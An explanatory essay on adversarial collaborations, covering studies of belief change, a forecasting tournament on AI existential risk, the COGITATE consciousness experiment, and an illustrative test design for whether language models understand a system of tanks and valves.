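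Ten of the 29 respondents said that someone had changed their beliefs, seven said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. One of them said that people become a little more open-minded but don't change their minds much.

These figures may well be too favourable. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Respondents also judged their own changes of mind from memory. However, several described results that supported each theory under different conditions, and in those cases neither side should have conceded completely.

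### Eighty hours on the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method in April and May 2023, though without a joint experiment. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the two groups "skeptics" and "concerned". Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and all 11 concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, discussing and making forecasts, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31.

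The sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussions did not account for all of that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they moved so little. Different expectations about the next few years explained only a small part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was what the testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, would find about AI systems' ability to operate on their own. On average, the answer would shrink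 the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

An average can be small even if one of the answers would matter a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person whose estimate is 25 per cent and would drop to 6.2 per cent if a certain event happened. This person sees only a 20 per cent chance of the event, and the more likely outcome, that it doesn't happen, would raise their estimate only slightly, to 29.7 per cent.

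The remaining disagreement was mostly about general outlook. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. In the terms used for the dispute about language models, the groups had different priors and evidential standards.

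This finding only partly applies to the debate about understanding. Researchers can test a model's abilities now instead of waiting until 2100, so they should be able to find stronger cruxes than these. But Rosenberg and colleagues could define a catastrophe precisely enough for 22 people to forecast it, and nobody has managed that for understanding. They also chose people who disagreed strongly, who may be harder to persuade than most researchers. In both debates, though, people can understand an opposing argument, spend weeks on it and still not accept it, so it would be unreasonable to expect sceptics and proponents to agree just because they had listened to each other.

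### Two theories of consciousness

COGITATE, the best-known recent adversarial collaboration to include a joint experiment, was about consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts the information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system are connected, and the most important region is towards the back of the brain.

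The opponents turned these theories into predictions about the same experiment. Global neuronal workspace theory implied a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theory implied that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while a person was looking at the image. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the protocol in February 2023, more than two years before the results, as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, and David Chalmers, who devised the test for verbal disputes.

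*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, summarises the outcome. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people with three techniques, and neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. The predicted burst did not occur when the image disappeared, and the predicted synchronisation did not last. Supporters of the workspace theory couldn't blame the instruments for the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, and other parts of the brain had responded when it disappeared.

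Dehaene and Tononi both coauthored *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which reported the results in Nature. The team didn't declare a winner and treated the failed predictions as counting against each theory without refuting its core. Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. The testing continues with a new protocol for monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

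COGITATE narrowed its dispute but didn't end it. Both sides accept the measurements and can argue only about what the results mean for the theories. The dispute over Apple's puzzles never got that far, because Apple's critics first had to find out which puzzles had a solution. A similar project on language models would have one difficulty that COGITATE didn't, because sceptics about understanding have no shared theory that they could derive a prediction from.

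### Why there is no such project on understanding

Nobody seems to have carried out an adversarial collaboration on whether language models understand. Such projects are rare on any subject. Isch and colleagues searched the literature for them in 2022 and had only 18 projects to contact, even after adding others they had heard of. But the question of whether language models understand has been so prominent for so long that there are probably also more specific reasons why nobody has tried one.

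One obstacle to an adversarial collaboration on understanding is that the sides are hard to represent. A commenter on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI*, which is about the risks of AI, points out that no single person speaks for all sceptics. The same is true of sceptics about understanding. A result that persuaded Mitchell would not answer Crane's objection about organisms. The method also requires each side to name a result that would count against its view, and sceptics who define understanding so that no machine could have it can't do that. A purely theoretical project might suit them better. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for disputes that experiments can't decide.

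The pace of development is another difficulty. COGITATE took more than two years to go from published protocol to published results. A study of language models that took as long would report on systems that hardly anyone still used, and proponents could dismiss any failure as out of date. Outsiders also can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models.

Language models could save some time in adversarial collaborations. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used them to organise the arguments and suggest experiments in a dispute about whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a crowd. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, had models play the opponents as well. Each model defended one of three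 theories of how people sort things into categories, and the system had to identify which theory had produced a set of simulated data. It always succeeded when the data had no noise, but it stopped recognising one of the theories once more than a tenth of the responses were random. A sceptic about language models may not want one to design the test, though a human arbiter could check its suggestions.

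The method would already suit some narrower disputes. For example, Webb and colleagues could quickly agree with Lewis and Mitchell on a version of the shuffled-alphabet puzzle that needs no counting.

### What a design might look like

The following illustrative design addresses Petra and Simon's question about tanks and valves. Nobody has proposed or run it, and all the numbers are invented.

The two sides would test whether a particular model can predict the effect of changing one part of an unfamiliar system, and whether it does so by representing the system. Their agreement would state that this is one of several senses of "understand", so a sceptic who requires bodily experience or communicative intent could take part without giving up that requirement.

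After the developers have finished training the model, a program generates 1,000 random layouts of six tanks, which the model has therefore not seen, and describes each in words, with the sentences in random order. Each question is whether a particular tank will still fill if a particular valve is closed. Half the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores 50 per cent on average. In half of the layouts, the valves work backwards and let water through when closed, so familiar problems are a misleading guide. The program also checks that every question has exactly one correct answer. The two sides agree in advance on the prompt, the output limit and the model's access to other software, and give the same questions to a group of people with pencil and paper.

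The researchers use a separate set of layouts to find where the model represents whether a valve is open. They then change that representation from "open" to "closed" without changing the text, as Li and colleagues did with the discs in Othello. If the model relies on this representation, its answers should change for the tanks that depend on the valve and stay the same for the others. The researchers also make random changes of the same size for comparison.

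The model passes the answer test if it gets at least 90 per cent right with ordinary valves and at least 90 per cent right with backward ones. If people score lower than that, it only has to match them. It passes the internal test if at least 70 per cent of the answers that should change do so correctly, at most 10 per cent of the others change, and random edits have little effect.

Before anyone runs the test, both sides agree on how probable each combination of results is if the model has the ability and if it doesn't. To show what each result would mean, the last column of the table starts from a sceptic who gives a 10 per cent chance that the model has the ability and a proponent who gives 70 per cent.

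| Answers | Internal test | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Sceptic and proponent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 60% | 5% | 57% and 97% |
| Pass | Fail | 25% | 25% | 10% and 70% |
| Fail | Pass | 10% | 5% | 18% and 82% |
| Fail | Fail | 5% | 65% | 1% and 15% |

Mixed results would settle little. If the model answered well but failed the internal test, it might be using shortcuts, or the researchers might have looked for the representation in the wrong form, as happened at first with Othello-GPT. If it passed only the internal test, it might have a sound mechanism that other mechanisms override, as in the models that often failed to close brackets despite having a mechanism that could do it correctly.

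The two start 60 percentage points apart. The test would shrink that gap to about 41 points on average by the proponent's estimate of how likely each result is, and to about 31 by the sceptic's. Either reduction is far larger than the 5 per cent in the study of AI risk, but only because these two agreed on all eight probabilities. If the sceptic thought that a model without the ability would pass both tests 40 per cent of the time, a double pass would raise their probability that the model has the ability only from 10 to 14 per cent. The arbiter would then have to ask the sceptic which shortcut could survive both the backward valves and the internal edits, and the two sides could change the layouts to rule it out.
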